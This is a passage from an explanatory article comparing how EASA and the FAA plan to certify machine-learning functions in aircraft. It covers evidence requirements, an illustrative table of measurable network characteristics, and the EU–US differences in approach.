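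Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Darren Cofer of Collins, conclude that machine learning can be certified under existing processes if applicants provide enough data and analysis. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the issue paper is an agreement about how to show compliance, not an approval of the finished equipment. They don't report that the function has entered service. They also give no error rate or number of test cases, so an outsider can't judge how demanding the tests were.

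The old algorithm also made the function unusually easy to assess. Suppose the function has six inputs and engineers try 20 values of each, which makes 64 million combinations. If the old algorithm takes a tenth of a second for each, 100 processors could calculate all the answers in about 18 hours, and engineers could compare every answer with the network's. They can't do the same for a runway detector, which has far too many possible inputs and no older program to supply the answers.

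### Standards first or cases first

EASA is writing general objectives before it approves the first applications. This lets applicants see early what EASA will probably ask for, and two companies with similar detectors should face similar demands. EASA also has to fit its rules to the AI Act. Its AI programme manager adds a technical reason, that machine learning requires a shift from assuring the design to assuring the learning. If the old methods don't work, every applicant will need new ones, so it makes sense to write them down once.

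The FAA prefers to start with individual projects and standardise later. FAA (2023) slides describe machine learning as "difficult to verify and validate (for certification)", and the agency's 2024 roadmap therefore proposes starting small. Applicants use the existing safety processes except where these are clearly inadequate, and the FAA addresses the gaps case by case. It wants to gain early experience in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Initial approvals will cover only models that stop learning before they enter service.

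In practice, EASA and the FAA differ less than this suggests. EASA also handles early projects case by case, through special conditions, and the FAA also wants industry standards. Both start with static networks in less critical roles. Research has concentrated on similar systems. For example, a 2024 NASA report on evidence for learned components in aircraft focuses on static networks trained offline by supervised learning.

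They disagree more seriously about what the evidence should cover. The FAA objects that the draft ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises the development process over the model that ends up in the aircraft. It wants applicants to set requirements for six measurable characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets them. The questions in the table are invented examples for a cruise-level adviser.

| Characteristic | What it measures | Question an assessor might ask |
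|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Does the network agree with the old algorithm? |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | What does it recommend if the stated weight is impossible? |
| Expected error | Statistical size of the error in use | How far off is a typical recommendation on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, in statistical terms | How likely is it to be within 1,000 feet of the best altitude? |
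| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes | Can one extra passenger move the recommendation by 4,000 feet? |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Do they include a nearly empty aircraft in a strong headwind? |

The FAA is right that a good process doesn't guarantee a good network, and for a level D adviser these measurements may be nearly all the evidence an authority needs. But measurement gets harder as the permitted failure rate falls, and at level A it is impractical even for conventional software. If authorities ever raise the cap, they will need evidence about the learning process that they trust as much as they trust a code review. EASA's approach at least begins to build that evidence, though little operating experience yet shows whether its objectives lead to safer networks.

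EASA has different concerns about the standard. It needs the document in time for its own rulemaking, and the delay to the end of 2026 makes this concern more pressing. It also wants the standard to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to draw on a wide range of real projects.

Few approvals exist to test either route. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 account of its recent work lists only guidance, research and proposed rules, with no approved system. For the United States, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one example in detail, the Collins agreement.

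A manufacturer that sells in both the EU and the US may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one network. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep useful systems out of aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing EU–US safety agreement, under which each authority can accept the other's findings. They also want the authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses, so that a company with its own cruise-level adviser would know what evidence to prepare before its first meeting with the FAA.
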